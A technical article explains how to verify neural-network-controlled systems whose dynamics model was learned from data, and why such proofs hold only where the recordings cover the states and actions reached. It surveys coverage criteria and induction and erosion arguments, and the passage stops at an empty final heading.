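# Keeping verified trajectories within the training data of a learned dynamics model

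## Learned dynamics, reachable sets and regions without data

A learned dynamics model is a function, usually a neural network, that predicts how a physical system will move. Engineers fit one to recordings of the system when its equations of motion are unknown or too awkward to use, as with a robot arm that pushes an object across a table. Verification software can then prove that the model, combined with the controller (the program that steers the system), never reaches a failure such as a collision. The proof carries over to the real robot only if the model predicts well at the states the robot passes through, and the recordings are evidence of that only in the region they cover. Outside that region, the network still returns predictions, and an ordinary verifier uses them like any others. One response is to restrict the proof to the covered region and count any trajectory that leaves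 it as a failure, even if the model predicts no harm.

### States, actions and the closed loop

The state x of a system is a list of numbers that, together with the action, determines what happens next. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) uses a textbook example, a car in a valley whose engine is too weak to climb straight out. Its state is a position p and a velocity v. The action u is −1 for a push to the left, 0 for no push or 1 for a push to the right. Without disturbances, one time step changes p to p + v and v to v + 0.0015u − 0.0025 cos(3p).

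The true dynamics, written f, give the next state x⁺ = f(x, a) from the current state x and the action a. A controller π picks the action from the state, a = π(x); for the car, it is a small neural network. Substituting the controller into the dynamics gives the closed loop, x⁺ = f(x, π(x)), in which each state determines the next. Without noise, the initial state therefore determines the whole trajectory.

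### How engineers train a dynamics model

For many systems nobody has the equations, and engineers train a model g to stand in for f. They run the system, with random actions or under some existing controller, and record transitions: triples (xᵢ, aᵢ, xᵢ⁺) of a state, the action taken there and the state that followed. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the average squared prediction error over the N recorded transitions small:

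(1/N) Σᵢ ‖g(xᵢ, aᵢ) − xᵢ⁺‖²

Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, use this loss, except that their network predicts the change in the state instead of the next state. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, run the model for several steps on its own predictions before comparing them with the recording, and give later steps more weight.

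The training loss is an average over recorded transitions only, so it can be small even if the error is large at a few of them. States far from every recording contribute nothing to the loss, so the network's output there depends on its architecture, its initial weights and what it learned from other states. Held-out transitions from the same recordings miss the same states, so testing on them does not reveal errors there.

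An experiment in *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), a study of robot policies, isolates the effect of coverage. The researchers trained the same dynamics model on two datasets. Both contained the same 200 expert demonstrations plus 1,000 further episodes, which came from a policy with wide coverage in one dataset and from a narrower policy in the other. On a common set of held-out episodes, the model trained on the wider data had lower prediction error at every horizon on both tasks. This is good evidence that coverage affects accuracy, but the error is again an average, so it doesn't limit how wrong a model can be at a particular uncovered state. The experiment also involved no verification.

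### Proving something about every trajectory

A simulation follows one initial state. A safety claim usually concerns a whole set of them, and no finite number of simulations can settle it. A verifier therefore starts from the set of initial states, R₀, and pushes all of it through the closed loop at once. Write h(x) = g(x, π(x)) for the learned closed loop, the model and the controller running together. Then

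Rₖ₊₁ = { h(x) : x ∈ Rₖ }

and Rₖ is the reachable set at step k: every state that the loop can occupy after k steps. If none of the sets R₀, R₁, …, R_K contains an unsafe state, the learned loop is safe for K steps from every initial state in R₀. The number K is the horizon.

Exact reachable sets are intractable to compute for nonlinear systems under neural network control, according to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025). Verifiers instead compute an enclosure Eₖ, a set with a simple shape, often a box, that contains all of Rₖ and usually other states as well.

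Julian and Kochenderfer do this very simply, by cutting the car's state space into 341,523 small rectangles. For each rectangle, a neural network verifier finds which of the three actions the controller can choose somewhere inside it. They then bound the positions and velocities those actions can lead to, and mark every rectangle that the resulting shape touches. The marked rectangles form the next enclosure. Over successive steps, the enclosure shrank until only the goal position remained, which proves that the car reaches the goal from every start.

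Most newer tools do not use such a grid. Many of them build on CROWN, a method that finds two linear functions that bound a network's output from below and above over a box of inputs. Because the functions are linear, it is easy to compute the minimum of the lower one and the maximum of the upper one over the box, and these values set the sides of the next box.

If the enclosure avoids every unsafe state, so does the reachable set, because the enclosure contains the reachable set at every step. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows this containment by the standard induction. At the start, E₀ = R₀. If Eₖ contains Rₖ, then h(Eₖ) contains h(Rₖ), which is Rₖ₊₁. The verifier builds Eₖ₊₁ to contain h(Eₖ), so Eₖ₊₁ also contains Rₖ₊₁. If the enclosure never touches an unsafe state, then no trajectory of the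 loop does either, and Xie and Alanwar's software returns PROVEN. Otherwise it returns UNKNOWN, which means that the loop may be unsafe, or that it may be safe but the enclosure is too loose to prove it.

Looseness in computed reachable sets often comes from treating the state and the action as independent. For example, the system x⁺ = x + a with the controller π(x) = −0.5x halves the state at each step, so initial states in [−0.8, 0.8] lead to the reachable set [−0.4, 0.4]. A verifier that bounds the controller first gets actions in [−0.4, 0.4]. If it then allows every such action at every state, as Julian and Kochenderfer's method does within a rectangle, it computes [−1.2, 1.2], which is three times as wide as the true set. Splitting the initial set into smaller pieces reduces the excess but creates many more pieces to process.

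Shen and Chou's tool, DiffReach, tracks linear relations between the variables, which would remove all the excess in this example. But real networks are not linear, and each step starts with the excess from the step before. For a discrete-time quadrotor model, Shen and Chou found a median enclosure volume 1.3 times that of a densely sampled set of reachable states, rising to 1.9 times with a horizon five times as long. For a continuous-time quadrotor under a neural controller, the ratio rose from 1.9 to 18.6. These figures exclude runs in which the volume became infinite.

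### What happens where there are no data

The verifier takes as inputs the initial set, the model's weights, the controller, the unsafe set and the horizon, but not the training data. A neural network gives an output for every input of the right dimension, and CROWN can bound that output over any box, whether the box contains ten thousand recorded transitions or none. The bounds on g's predictions are equally rigorous in both cases.

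For example, in one of their speed tests, Shen and Chou computed reachable sets for an untrained dynamics network with three hidden layers of 96 units and random weights. This is a sensible way to time a tool, and the enclosures were valid for that network, even though it described no physical system.

Verification researchers generally acknowledge this limit. Xie and Alanwar write that each of their certificates is a statement about the map itself. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) train controllers with safety proofs over many steps. They assume that the transition function is a neural network and that the verifier knows it. Their proofs are complete under that assumption, but the assumption is in doubt when the model has been fitted to recordings. Gupta and Hwang go further and add an error term to the model, since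 biased sampling may have made it inaccurate. But they estimate the error bound from validation data and apply it at every state, including states unlike any in that data.

One reason an enclosure can enter a region without data is that trajectories of the real system go there. The proof then depends on predictions that nobody has checked, and the verifier may return PROVEN for a controller that fails on the real machine.

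In the second case, only the excess part of the enclosure leaves the data, while the real trajectories stay inside. Suppose, in the halving example, that the data cover the states from −1 to 1 and that the model is exact on them. No trajectory gets beyond 0.8, but the loose enclosure [−1.2, 1.2] extends past the data on both sides, so at the next step the verifier has to bound g over two strips where no data constrain it. If g takes extreme values there, the enclosure grows sharply and the verifier returns UNKNOWN for a provable property. The proof remains sound, because the enclosure still contains the successor of every state that the system visits. But the verifier stores only the box, so it cannot determine whether the part outside the data contains real trajectories or only slack.

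In machine learning, the missing check is called out-of-distribution analysis. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) describes it as studying whether a learned model is queried outside the support of its training data, roughly the region where the process that produced the data could have produced more data.

### What current tools can handle

Verifying a control loop in which both the dynamics and the controller are neural networks is now practical for systems of moderate size. DiffReach does this in discrete and continuous time. On the random network, it ran about a hundred times as fast as a standard CROWN implementation, with enclosures nearly as tight, and it was fast enough to replan about ten times a second while a real robot arm pushed a T-shaped block. Its reachability algorithms take a model, an initial box and a horizon, but no description of the training set, so they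 do not check for data coverage. Shen and Chou state that the guarantees hold for the learned dynamics, and suggest adding calibrated error bounds to the reachable sets.

The field's shared benchmarks also include learned dynamics and regions specified without reference to data. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark in which a small network trained to approximate a quadrotor moving in a plane replaces the quadrotor, and the verifier must certify that the controller stabilises it. Another benchmark, from Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, has nine control tasks with two to six state dimensions and requires safety properties to hold at every state in a box. The box is defined by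 a lower and an upper limit for each dimension, regardless of whether anyone has data from its corners.

One exception is *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026), which plans robot motions from camera images using a model that predicts in a compressed internal state space. The method fits an ellipsoid around the internal states of a calibration dataset. As a coverage check during planning, it requires every computed reachable set to stay inside that ellipsoid. The guarantee is weaker than the proofs above because it holds only with a chosen probability, and only if the model's errors in operation are statistically interchangeable with its errors on the calibration data.

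### A running example

A system with a single state variable is enough to show the whole difficulty. Suppose that engineers have trained a model and fixed a controller, and that the learned closed loop works out as

x⁺ = 1.2x

so that each step moves the state 20 per cent further from zero. States of 1.5 and above are unsafe.

The recordings cover the states from −1 to 1. In general, a covered region D consists of pairs of states and actions, but here the controller fixes the action at each state, so D can be just the interval [−1, 1]. Inside D, the real next state differs from the model's prediction, 1.2x, by at most ε = 0.05. Nothing is known about the model's error outside D.

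At x = 0.5, the model predicts 0.6, and the real next state lies between 0.55 and 0.65. At x = 1.1, the model predicts 1.32, which is below the safety limit of 1.5, but the real next state could be 1.32 or 3.

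## What it means for a state to be covered by the data

In the running example, the recordings cover the interval from −1 to 1, with no explanation of how that interval was determined. Real recordings are a finite list of points with gaps between them, so an engineer has to decide which unrecorded points count as covered. Four common criteria are the support of the distribution that produced the data, its density, distance to the recorded points, and the trained model's uncertainty. These criteria roughly agree on easy data but can give opposite answers about the same point when the data is harder.

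### The support

The process that generates the recordings (initial states, a controller, some random exploration) assigns a probability to every region of states and actions. The support of this distribution is the smallest closed set with probability 1, the definition used in *Learning Approximate Forward Reachable Sets Using Separating Kernels* (Thorpe, Ortiz and Oishi, 2020). Equivalently, a point belongs to the support if every ball around it, however small, has positive probability.

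If engineers draw states and actions uniformly from a box, the support is that box, and they know it exactly. Suppose instead they run the controller a = −x and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each action. At x = 0.5, the recorded actions cluster around −0.5. An action of 7 is 75 standard deviations away and has a density of about 10⁻¹²²¹. That density is still positive, so the pair (0.5, 7) belongs to the support, as does every other action at that state. With Gaussian noise on the state as well, the support is the whole space, so restricting a proof to the support excludes no states or actions. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even the slightest Gaussian noise makes a density positive everywhere. Real motors have limits, but clipping the noise at those limits still leaves every action the motor can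 perform in the support.

### Density level sets

The usual repair is to demand a minimum density. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, whose method steers a system so that it stays near its training data, define the covered region as

D_c = { (x, a) : p(x, a) ≥ c }

where p is the density of the recorded pairs and c is a positive number. If the states in the noisy example are uniform on [−1, 1], a level of c = 0.1 keeps the pairs whose action lies within about 0.24 of −x. That band contains 98.6 per cent of the data and excludes the action of 7.

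Kang and colleagues note that a model may be inaccurate even at a point that is in the distribution. One reason is that accuracy depends on how much data lies near the point, while the density measures only the share of the data there. The expected number of recordings in a small cell is the total number N times the density times the cell's volume. The density's level sets don't change with N, but where the density is 0.1, a square with sides of 0.1 holds about ten recordings on average if N is 10,000 and only a tenth of a recording if N is 100.

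### States and actions together

Without the noise, every recorded action is exactly −x. The recordings still contain every state and every action from −1 to 1, but the recorded pairs all lie on one diagonal of the square of possible pairs. Checking the state and the action separately would accept the pair (0.5, 0.5), although no recorded pair is close to it.

If the true dynamics are x⁺ = x + a, then every recorded next state is 0, and a model of the form g(x, a) = k(x + a) fits the recordings perfectly for any k. At (0.5, 0.5), the real next state is 1, but a model with k = −3 predicts −3.

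Coverage is therefore a property of state-action pairs. In the running example, writing D as an interval of states is valid only if the recordings at those states contain actions close to the ones the controller π now chooses. Recordings made under an older controller may contain all the same states but lack those actions. Kang and colleagues show how much the source of the data matters, using a two-dimensional system that spirals outwards if left alone. When they draw actions from a Gaussian centred on zero, the data are densest around a = 0, where the system drifts away, whereas a stabilising controller with added noise gives data that are densest around the actions that hold the system in place.

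Without noise, level sets are also undefined, because all the probability lies on a line, which has no area, so the distribution has no density. As the noise shrinks, the peak density rises from about 2 at a standard deviation of 0.1 to about 200 at 0.001. A cautious controller therefore produces very high densities over a very thin set.

### Density depends on coordinates

Let x be uniform on [0, 1], so that its density is 1 everywhere and no point is more covered than another. Then describe the same recordings by y = x². The rule for changing coordinates divides the old density by the rate at which the new coordinate changes, here 2x, which gives

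p(y) = 1 / (2√y)

The level set where the density is at least 1 previously contained every point. It now contains only the points with y ≤ 1/4, which means x ≤ 1/2, so half of the recordings fall outside it even though the system, the data and the value of c are unchanged.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can produce any ranking of the points by density, even when the true density is known perfectly. If the density p is positive everywhere and s is any continuous score that stays above some positive number, stretching one coordinate at the rate p/s changes the density to p divided by p/s, which is s. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely choose coordinates to mislead a detector. But roboticists do choose between coordinates such as joint angles and hand position, and a nonlinear change from one to the other reorders the densities. A change of units, from metres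 to centimetres, keeps the order, but the old value of c no longer applies.

A ratio of two densities avoids the problem because the stretching factor appears in both and cancels. If the background density in the example is uniform in x, the ratio is 1 at every point in either coordinate. The engineer has to choose the background density, which at least makes the assumption explicit. Any continuous, invertible change of coordinates also preserves the support, although it can change the distances between points.

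### The densest point can be far from every sample

In many dimensions, almost no samples from a Gaussian fall near its mean, where the density is highest, although most do in one or two dimensions. If x has d independent Gaussian coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, its density is proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2), which is highest at the origin. But ‖x‖² is a sum of d squares that average 1 each, so for large d it is usually close to d, and samples lie about √d from the origin. The region near the origin has so little volume that almost no probability falls in it, despite the higher density.

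Samples from a standard Gaussian rarely lie near its densest point even in sixteen dimensions, about the number needed for a quadrotor with twelve state variables and four motors. In two dimensions, 39 per cent of samples lie within a distance of 1 from that point. In sixteen, about six in a hundred million do, so a million recordings would probably include none. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a Gaussian over images, centred on a uniformly grey one, that never produces anything resembling the grey image. *StressDream* (2026), which searches for difficult predictions from video models, relies on the same fact to keep its noise inputs realistic.

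The region that holds nearly all the samples is the typical set. For a distribution with entropy H, the average value of −log p, the version for single points is

{ x : | −log p(x) − H | ≤ δ }

for some small tolerance δ. It excludes points whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. For the standard Gaussian, it is a shell of radius √d.

It is less clear whether a verifier should exclude the centre of the shell. Typicality describes whether a point looks like a draw from the distribution, whereas verification depends on whether g is accurate there. The centre has recordings on all sides, so a smooth function might interpolate well across it. But if there are no recordings nearby, neither its high density nor its central position is evidence that g interpolates well there.

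### Foreign images with high densities

So far, the true density has been available. In practice, engineers fit a density model to the recordings, and researchers were surprised to find that a neural one can assign higher densities to unfamiliar data than to data like its training set. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a normalizing flow, a network whose invertible layers allow it to compute densities exactly, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on unseen CIFAR-10 photographs and on photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. In bits per dimension, where a lower value means a higher density, the house numbers averaged 2.389 and the CIFAR-10 photographs 3.464. Over the 3,072 numbers that make up an image, the gap is about 3,300 bits. Two other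 kinds of density model made the same error. A flow trained on house numbers, as expected, gave them higher densities than it gave the CIFAR-10 photographs.

The 2019 paper on typicality proposed that house numbers lie in a region where density is high but samples almost never fall, like the centre of the Gaussian. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blamed the fitted models instead. They argue that the CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number, even in infinitely many samples, so its true density there is zero and any positive value is an estimation error. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that premise, because a trace of Gaussian noise in the images would make the true density positive. Under either explanation, an engineer who has only the fitted model faces the same failure.

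An identity that Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, take from earlier work explains why the effect runs one way. Let P be the training distribution, Q a foreign one and p_θ the fitted density. Then

E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = KL(Q‖p_θ) − KL(P‖p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

The left side is positive when the training data have the higher log-density on average. Each KL term measures how badly p_θ fits a distribution, so KL(P‖p_θ) is small for a well-trained model. But if the foreign data vary much less than the training data, H(Q) − H(P) is strongly negative and can outweigh KL(Q‖p_θ) and make the left side negative. House numbers are simpler images than photographs of animals, and *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports that density falls as an image's complexity rises. Karczewski,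 Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for the images with the highest density under diffusion models in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* and found cartoon-like drawings and blurs, although the training data contained no cartoons.

All of this evidence comes from images, but the states of most verified systems are short lists of numbers. The record is much better for such data. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, fitted flows to 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns, and measured how often a normal point received a higher density than an anomalous one. Averaged over the datasets, this happened for 86 per cent of pairs, the best result of the 14 methods. The rate fell below half on only one dataset, where most of the competing detectors also did worse than chance. Kim and colleagues attribute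 the flows' success to the low dimension of the tables and the weak correlation between their columns.

Recordings from a controlled system are low-dimensional, but their columns are often strongly correlated. If a = −x plus a little noise, for example, the action is almost a function of the state, so the two columns together contain little more variation than one. Many of the tables on which the flow did not rank in the top two had this kind of redundancy. The study included no dynamics data, so how flows behave on recorded transitions is still unknown. Even at 86 per cent, one pair in seven is in the wrong order, which is respectable for an alarm but far too inaccurate for a premise in a safety proof.

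A low-dimensional density model can also fail simply because its family of densities is poorly chosen. If the data form two clusters, near −1 and 1, a single Gaussian fitted to them peaks at 0, where there are no data. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) uses a one-dimensional example of this kind to argue that a poor choice of family is enough to produce the paradox.

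Zhang and colleagues also proved that, for any score, there are foreign distributions for which using the score to distinguish them from the training data works no better than chance. This need not be a problem for coverage. A foreign source can go undetected by a density score if it produces only a few of the points that share each density value. If those points are well represented in the dynamics model's training data, it doesn't matter that they come from a different source.

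### Nearness to recorded samples

To remedy the image failure, Kim and Yoon compare each test image with stored features of the training images, add more noise the less similar it is, and pass the result to the flow. This improves detection, but detection works about as well when the flow receives only the noise, so the information about what is foreign must come from the comparison with the stored features.

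We can use that comparison directly and count a pair (x, a) as covered if some recorded pair lies within a distance r of it. The pair (0.5, 0.5) is 0.71 away from the line a = −x, so any smaller r excludes it. The centre of the sixteen-dimensional Gaussian is also uncovered unless r is large. Unlike a density, this definition reflects the size of the dataset, because each new recorded pair adds a ball of radius r to the covered region. Given a limit on how quickly the model's error can change, we can also use the distance to the data to bound that error.

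Measuring coverage by distance requires a scale for comparing metres with radians and newtons, and a poor choice can make a large change in one variable look negligible. It also lets a single faulty sensor reading cover a whole ball around it, which a density level set would probably exclude. Thorpe and colleagues' support estimator is a smoother version of the same idea. It scores a point by its similarity to all the samples, with a similarity that decays exponentially with distance, and accepts any point that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring sample. The estimated set converges to the support as the number of samples grows, but for a finite number it may be too large or too small.

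### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The remaining approach is to examine the trained model instead of the data. Many parameter settings could have generated the same recordings, and epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which one is right, as *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) explains. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise in the system itself. For example, a wheel on gravel slips by a different amount each time.

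If several plausible models each predict a mean and a variance for the next state, the total variance splits into two parts:

total variance = average of the predicted variances + variance of the predicted means

The average of the predicted variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the predicted means is the epistemic part. Suppose two models both predict 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3 for the wheel on gravel. The aleatoric part is 0.09 and the epistemic part is zero. At x = 1.1 in the running example, one model might predict 1.32 and another 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. The aleatoric part is then 0.0001 and the epistemic part is 0.71. A coverage check has to use the epistemic part alone, or it will reject well-recorded states because they are noisy.

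Engineers often estimate the epistemic part of the uncertainty by training several networks from different initial weights and measuring how much their predictions differ. But the networks can agree even where there is no data. In the example with a = −x, the quantity x + a is zero in every recording, so the training loss does not depend on k, and training leaves k at its initial value. Ten models that start with k near zero will all predict a next state near 0 for the pair (0.5, 0.5), where the true next state is 1. Agreement beyond the data can also be justified. If the dynamics are linear, a few varied and precise recordings determine them everywhere, but the uncertainty estimate is then only as reliable as the assumption of linearity.

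### Which notion for which use

For a formal proof, nearness is the most useful basis, because it is measured from actual recordings and can lead to an explicit error bound ε. The support works well when engineers choose the sampling region themselves, and in theorems that assume unlimited data. Density level sets suit planning and reinforcement learning, where a controller should favor states that are common in the data and an occasional misjudgement is tolerable. They work best with few dimensions, fixed physical coordinates and enough noise in the actions to spread out the data. Epistemic uncertainty is the natural guide to where to record next, since it is high where new data would change the model. Using low disagreement between networks in a proof would require separate evidence that it implies low error.

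## Assuming coverage and proving coverage

Once an engineer has chosen the covered region D, a verifier can use it in two ways. It can assume coverage, ignoring every state-action pair outside D and proving that the trajectory is safe if it stays in D. Or it can prove coverage by showing that every pair the closed loop reaches lies in D. Both uses add the same condition to the verifier's problem, that pairs lie in D, but only proving coverage supports a conclusion about where the real system goes.

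### A proof that holds for any dynamics

In the running example, D is the interval [−1, 1] and the unsafe states begin at 1.5, so a trajectory that stays in D cannot reach an unsafe state. A verifier can prove this conditional claim without analyzing the model or the controller. Suppose that the true system follows x⁺ = 1.2x exactly and starts at 0.9. Its next three states are 1.08, 1.296 and 1.555, and the last is unsafe. The claim is still true, because it covers only trajectories that stay in D and this one left on its first step.

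Hardware engineers know this problem as vacuity. The rule "every request receives an acknowledgement" is true of a circuit that never receives a request. Researchers at IBM found that typically 20 per cent of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design, and that such passes always point to a real problem (cited in Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010). Changing the factor 1.2 to 100 exposes the vacuity here, because the proof still succeeds.

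The same mistake can be harder to spot in a reachability computation. Suppose the verifier starts from [−0.5, 0.5], allows for the model error of 0.05 at each step, and cuts each enclosure back to D before computing the next one. No enclosure can then extend beyond 1.2 × 1 + 0.05 = 1.25, so the verifier reports safety for every horizon. Yet a system that follows x⁺ = 1.2x from 0.5 reaches 1.79 on the seventh step. The verifier misses this because cutting the enclosures discards every trajectory that leaves D.

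Differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proofs about differential equations, distinguishes assuming that a solution stays in a region from proving it. Qian and Platzer (2026) use this logic in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* to check the output of reachability software. A formula can assume that a solution stays in a region Q, called a domain constraint, and it then applies only while the solution stays there. The differential cut rule lets a proof add another constraint to Q, but only after showing that the solution stays within that constraint.

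### When an assumption is unavoidable

Assumptions are normal in this field. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collects 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime monitoring. In its scheme, a guarantee about a model applies to the real system only if the assumptions hold for that system. Model validity, which includes the claim that a model is accurate over a stated operating domain, was the second most common kind of assumption, with 14.3 per cent of the labels.

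Some assumptions concern things the designer does not control. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out that nobody can prove an assumption about a component's environment until that environment is fixed, so they monitor the assumption after deployment. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) monitor assumptions for closed-loop systems with neural controllers. Their monitors estimate the probability that each assumption behind a safety proof still holds, and combine the estimates into one confidence value. In tests on a car in a valley and an underwater vehicle, the combined value predicted safety violations better than the individual monitors.

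A coverage monitor could raise its alarm too late. If the alarm comes at 1.08, the state is already in a region without data, where a backup controller designed with the same model has no guarantee either. Unlike an assumption about the weather or other drivers, coverage concerns the system's own states and actions. The verifier computes enclosures of these states and actions anyway, so it can check them against D before deployment.

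In some adaptive control work, a neural network learns the dynamics while the system runs, and the theorems rely on the network being accurate over a bounded set of states. According to *Adaptive Neural Control with Desired Approximation* (2025), designers usually assume this set without giving its size. The paper proposes feeding the network the desired state instead of the actual one, because the designer knows in advance where the desired state will go.

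### From covered enclosures to the true trajectory

To discharge the obligation, the verifier needs a chain of sets E₀, E₁, …, E_K that provably contain the true trajectory. Write h(x) = g(x, π(x)) for the learned closed loop, as before. Four premises are enough:

- **Start:** the true initial state x₀ lies in E₀.
- **Accuracy:** at every pair (x, a) in D, the true next state f(x, a) is within ε of the prediction g(x, a).
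- **Coverage:** for every k below K and every state x in Eₖ, the pair (x, π(x)) lies in D.
- **Growth:** Eₖ₊₁ contains every point within ε of h(Eₖ), the set of the model's predictions from Eₖ.

Under these premises, the true state xₖ lies in Eₖ at every step up to K. The start premise gives this for k = 0. If it holds at some step k below K, then the pair (xₖ, π(xₖ)) lies in D by coverage, so the true next state is within ε of h(xₖ) by accuracy. Since h(xₖ) belongs to h(Eₖ), the growth premise puts the true next state in Eₖ₊₁. If no Eₖ contains an unsafe state, the real system is safe for K steps.

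The verifier can check coverage and growth by computation, because they involve only g, π, D and ε. Accuracy is the only premise that involves f over a whole region, and the data have to support it, usually through a bound on how fast the error can grow with distance from the recordings.

With E₀ = [−0.5, 0.5], the running example gives

E₁ = [−0.65, 0.65], E₂ = [−0.83, 0.83], E₃ = [−1.046, 1.046]

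The set E₃ extends past D but is still valid, because the verifier computed it from E₂, which lies inside D. The proof therefore establishes safety for only three steps. A verifier that applied ε everywhere would continue to E₄ = [−1.305, 1.305] and report a fourth safe step. That step is unjustified because the true state could be 1.04 after three steps, and nothing limits where the system goes from there.

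### Why the induction is not circular

The proof uses the error bound to show that the trajectory stays in D, but the error bound holds only if the trajectory is in D. This looks circular, and *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) explains when such reasoning is sound. In its example, one process repeatedly copies d into c, another copies c into d, and both variables start at 0. Each process keeps the variable it writes at 0 as long as the other variable is 0. Together they keep both at 0, because the first variable to change would have to change while the other was still 0, which neither process allows.

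The argument fails for the property "the variable eventually equals 1". Each process satisfies it if the other does, but together they leave both variables at 0 forever. The argument works for "always 0" because a trajectory can violate that property only at a definite moment, whereas there is no moment at which "eventually 1" becomes false. Properties that can be violated only at a definite moment are called safety properties, and "the trajectory stays in D" is one of them.

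In the induction above, coverage at step k gives the error bound for the move to step k + 1, and that bound locates the state at step k + 1. The induction never uses coverage at a step to prove coverage at the same step. Abadi and Lamport build this delay into their specifications by requiring the guarantee to hold at least one step longer than the assumption. A plain "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee" is too weak, because a system can break its guarantee first and still satisfy the statement if the assumption fails later. For example, "if the trajectory always stays in D, the robot never crashes" is true of a robot that crashes inside D at step 3 and slides out of D at step 4.

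### Erosion

A verifier can also put the margin for model error into D instead of the enclosures. Eroding D by ε means removing every point closer than ε to the outside:

D ⊖ ε = { z : every point closer than ε to z lies in D }

In the running example, the eroded set is [−0.95, 0.95]. If the current state is in D and the model predicts a next state in the eroded set, the true next state is in D, because it differs from the prediction by at most 0.05. This holds even at the endpoints, since D includes its own edge. Requiring predictions to lie in the eroded set shrinks the set of predictions that the verifier can accept, and with it the set of initial states.

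The guarantee covers one prediction from the true state, so it doesn't extend to repeated simulation, where each prediction starts from the previous one. From 0.5, the model predicts 0.6, 0.72 and 0.864, all inside the eroded set. But if the real system's next state is always 0.05 above what the model predicts from its current state, the system goes through 0.65 and 0.83 to 1.046, which is outside D. A verifier avoids this by applying the check to whole enclosures, which grow with the accumulated error.

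A robot that follows a plan can instead correct the error at each step. In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) plan a sequence of states with the learned model and require each planned state-action pair to lie in the eroded region. During execution, the controller adjusts each action so that the model predicts the robot will move from its actual state to the next planned state. The robot then misses that state by at most ε, however long the plan is.

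The correction moves the action as well as the state, and D contains state-action pairs. Under the controller a = −x, for example, a state that is off by ε comes with an action that is also off by ε, so the pair moves by √2 ε. Knuth and colleagues' margin of ε around a planned pair is enough for the displaced state alone, but it does not cover the corrected action. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, erode D by the sum of a bound on the distance from the plan and a bound on the correction to the action.

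Both papers compare their planners with versions that ignore D. On a two-dimensional system with 70 random start and goal pairs, Knuth and colleagues' robot never deviated more than 0.199 from its plan, within the bound of 0.215. Without the checks on coverage and on whether a correction exists, the largest deviation in a run averaged 8.7. Chou and colleagues' experiment comes closer to isolating coverage, because one of their comparison planners used the same error bound formula but could leave D. In 50 trials with a simulated car, that planner exceeded its bound 43 times, while the full method never did.

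Both papers study motion planning with simulated robots, and their guarantees hold only with a chosen probability. Neither paper verifies a fixed neural controller from a whole set of initial states. Still, the results show that proving coverage matters in practice, because a planner that searches freely will use the model in regions where the model is wrong.

### The first moment of exit

A proof in continuous time cannot use induction over time steps, because there is no next step. Chou and colleagues conclude that the real system stays in D because its deviation from the plan is small, but their bound on the deviation holds only while the system is in D. They do not explain in their proof why this reasoning is legitimate.

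The missing step can be proved by considering the first exit from D. Let D include its boundary, and suppose that the trajectory eventually leaves. Let T be the latest time up to which it has stayed inside. The error bound holds from the start until T, so the bound on the deviation is valid at T. If the erosion is larger than this bound requires, the state and action at T are strictly inside D. Because the trajectory is continuous, it then stays in D for some time after T, which contradicts the choice of T.

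Qian and Platzer include a general form of this argument as a proof rule. To show that a quantity e stays positive, it is enough to show that e starts positive and remains positive along every solution on which it has so far been at least zero. The difference between "positive" and "at least zero" serves the same purpose as the extra step in discrete time. Without it, the rule would let one prove that e stays at least zero by assuming that it does, and that proof would work for any motion.

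A similar problem arises in adaptive control. *Neural Network Adaptive Control with Long Short-Term Memory* (2023) relies on a network that is accurate only on a ball of states, and argues that the tracking error cannot cross the boundary of a smaller ball because an energy-like function V decreases there. The argument needs another condition because V also includes the errors in the network's weights, so it can fall while the tracking error grows. One fix is to use a region bounded by a constant value of V, which a trajectory cannot leave while V is falling on the boundary.

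The action can also be discontinuous. A digital controller holds each action for a while and then switches abruptly, so the state-action pair can jump out of D even though the state moves smoothly. The verifier therefore has to check the new pair at every switch.

### Between sampling instants

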